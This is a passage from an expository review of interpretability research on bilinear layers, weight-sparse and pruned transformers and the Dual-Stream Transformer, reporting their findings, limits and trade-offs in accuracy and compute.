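Instead of approximating a perceptron, one can build it so that its weights show the interactions directly. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, study layers in which each hidden unit multiplies two weighted sums of the inputs, with no ReLU or similar function. Any output of such a layer has the form

$$x^\top Q x = \sum_{i,j} q_{ij}\,x_i x_j$$

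which contains only squares and products of pairs. Nobody has to mask inputs or even run the model to find the interactions, because they are the entries of $Q$. But with 4,096 inputs, each output has about 8.4 million of them. To shorten the list, Pearce and colleagues rewrite it using the eigenvectors $v_i$ and eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $Q$:

$$x^\top Q x = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(v_i^\top x)^2$$

Each $v_i^\top x$ is a weighted sum of the inputs, and the output is additive in these new variables. The formula for $x_1x_2$ at the start of this section has this form, with eigenvalues ½ and −½.

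The method works best on small images. In a network trained on handwritten digits, only a few of the 512 eigenvalues for each digit were large. The two strongest positive eigenvectors for "5" detected its top stroke in two different positions. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. The top eigenvectors were fairly stable across training runs, with cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9. In networks trained without regularisation, the eigenvectors responded to stray pixels near the edge of the image, a sign of overfitting that was visible from the weights alone.

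Pearce and colleagues also found a circuit for negation in a six-layer transformer trained on children's stories. An output feature that raises the scores of positive words such as "safe" and "nice" becomes active when a feature for "not" and a feature favouring negative words are both active. The two main eigenvalues are 0.62 and −0.66, close to the equal and opposite pair that a pure product of two features would give. The corresponding eigenvectors predicted the output feature's activity with a correlation of 0.66, which leaves more than half of the variance unexplained, even though the researchers chose this example for its clarity.

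The method of Pearce and colleagues needs meaningful output directions. In the digit network these are the ten digits, but in a deep language model they came from sparse autoencoders, which brings back the problems of dictionaries. Each further bilinear layer can also double the interaction order, so two layers allow four-way interactions. The loss in capability is small, since bilinear layers matched ordinary gated ones for equal training time and did slightly worse for equal data.

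Attention can take a similar form. In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) replace the softmax with the product of two linear attention patterns. Each pattern multiplies two token vectors, and the result multiplies a fifth, so the layer is a polynomial of degree five. The researchers can compare whole networks from their weights without holding any attention pattern fixed. In one test, they trained a network on photographs of house numbers to answer "9" whenever an image contained a small black diamond. Their measure detected the change, while comparisons of outputs on images without the diamond missed it. They also applied the measure to a two-layer language model. Few others work on this, and *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) counts only three substantive works in its survey of tensor methods for interpretability.

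### Transformers with mostly zero weights

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025) trained networks with very few connections to shorten their internal sums. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, gradually reducing the share they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do the task with every other unit fixed at its average activity. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same training loss.

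The circuit for closing a string with the correct quotation mark has only 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. The first neuron determines where an attention head attends and the second determines what it copies, so the circuit explains both the attention pattern and its effect.

Another circuit distinguishes nested lists from flat ones. It marks each opening bracket and averages the marks over the text. Since softmax attention averages instead of counting, Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. The model did make this error, as did dense models of similar ability. This successful prediction is better evidence for the explanation than the circuit's small size.

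The main drawback of weight-sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar capability. Gao and colleagues doubt that weight-sparse models will ever reach the frontier. They also had trouble keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, a problem that *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still lists as open. A post titled *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* calls the extra compute "terrible" but argues that weight sparsity is a very simple way to be sure that the interactions are sparse.

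Searching for small circuits can produce one even for a meaningless task. A replication, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, also found that sparse models usually have smaller circuits. But it found a circuit of about 30 nodes that answers "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's with over 95% accuracy. The real task of choosing "he" or "she" took about 10 nodes.

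In another test, the model had to choose the pronoun for the first of two people in a sentence. The circuits came from sentences with one man and one woman, where choosing the pronoun opposite to the second person's gender also gives the right answer. Many of the circuits failed almost completely when both people had the same gender, although the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%. Circuits found with different random seeds also behaved differently. Freezing all other units creates an artificial network, much as masking most of a prompt creates an artificial text. The post concludes that the search method is flawed, but that sparse training isn't necessarily at fault.

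Removing weights from a trained network does not bring the same benefit. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) pruned vision transformers trained on ImageNet. Removing 70% of the weights doubled a measure of how well the networks split into separate groups, from 0.27 to 0.54. But the circuits for recognising each class grew slightly, from 15.0% of the nodes in the dense model to between 0.57 and 0.84 percentage points more in the pruned ones. The pruned circuits contained far fewer weights, but only because pruning had removed weights throughout the network.

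### The Dual-Stream Transformer

Sparsity can also apply to whole groups of connections. *The Dual-Stream Transformer* (Kerce and Fox, 2026) splits the residual stream into a token stream, which only attention updates, and a context stream, which only the perceptrons update. It also limits how information passes between attention heads. With independent mixing, each head has its own part of the vector and exchanges nothing with the others. With Kronecker mixing, heads exchange content through a single weight for each pair, so the interactions among six heads can be read from a table of 36 numbers.

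| Mixing between heads | Validation loss | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 2.42 | – |
| Kronecker in attention | 2.48 | 2.5% |
| Independent in attention | 2.50 | 3.3% |
| Independent in attention and perceptrons | 2.62 | 7.9% |

Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so the 7.9% increase in loss raises perplexity by about 22%. The unrestricted model in the table also has two streams. In a separate comparison, splitting the stream raised the loss by about 3%, so the total increase in loss over an ordinary transformer is larger than the table shows. The abstract gives the models' size as 29 million parameters, but the description of the experiments gives about 23 million. All the models learned from school materials, which are more orderly than most text.

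One version of the model comes close to the path expansion. Its token stream never changes, so what a head copies from a position depends only on the token there. Given the attention weights, each head's output is a sum with one term per token, even in the last layer. This version did about as well as the one with a changing token stream (2.66 against 2.67). But both streams feed into the attention weights without restriction, so the design doesn't explain why a head attends to a token.

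Kerce and Fox removed each stream in turn to show that the streams have different functions. The loss rose by 36% without the token stream and by 9.5% without the context stream, which shows that the model relies more on the token stream, but not that the streams hold separate kinds of information. Better evidence for specialisation is that one independent head attended most strongly to the noun a pronoun refers to in 48.3% of cases, compared with 25% to 30% for heads in the unrestricted model.

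### Are learned features as readable as named inputs?

A reader of a credit model knows what income is before looking at its curve, but the meaning of a learned feature is unknown until someone studies the texts that activate it and proposes a description, which may be wrong. Models that are additive over concepts have the same problem, though at least some of their concepts start with a label.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested whether short rules could describe when single weights matter. They removed a weight, recorded where the predictions changed, and had a language model write a rule for when the weight matters. They then tested the rule on new text. A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the damage, restoring it everywhere else undid no more than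 25%, and the rule applied to no more than half of the text.

In the weight-sparse coding model, 15.0% of the nonzero weights reliably passed, and in a second sparse model 9.6% did. The figures for two dense models were 1.5% and 0.4%. Sparse training helps, but about five out of six nonzero weights in the coding model still have no reliable short description. Even a good rule only predicts when a weight matters and doesn't explain what the weight does.

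The number of terms also matters. SIAN's pair model for intensive care has 45 functions, which apply to every patient. A pruned attribution graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, and it covers only one prompt. The weights of bilinear layers and weight-sparse transformers apply to every input, so their terms are more like shape functions.

Because the features can be chosen freely, any network is additive if its output counts as one feature, just as any text model is additive if the whole text counts as one input. A short sum over learned features is therefore informative only if a person can describe the features without referring to the output, and if the descriptions hold for new inputs. The circuit for quotation marks nearly meets these conditions, because "positive after a double quotation mark" is as easy to check as an input such as income. But Gao and colleagues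 found that only some of the circuit's nodes kept exactly the same meaning across the rest of the training data.
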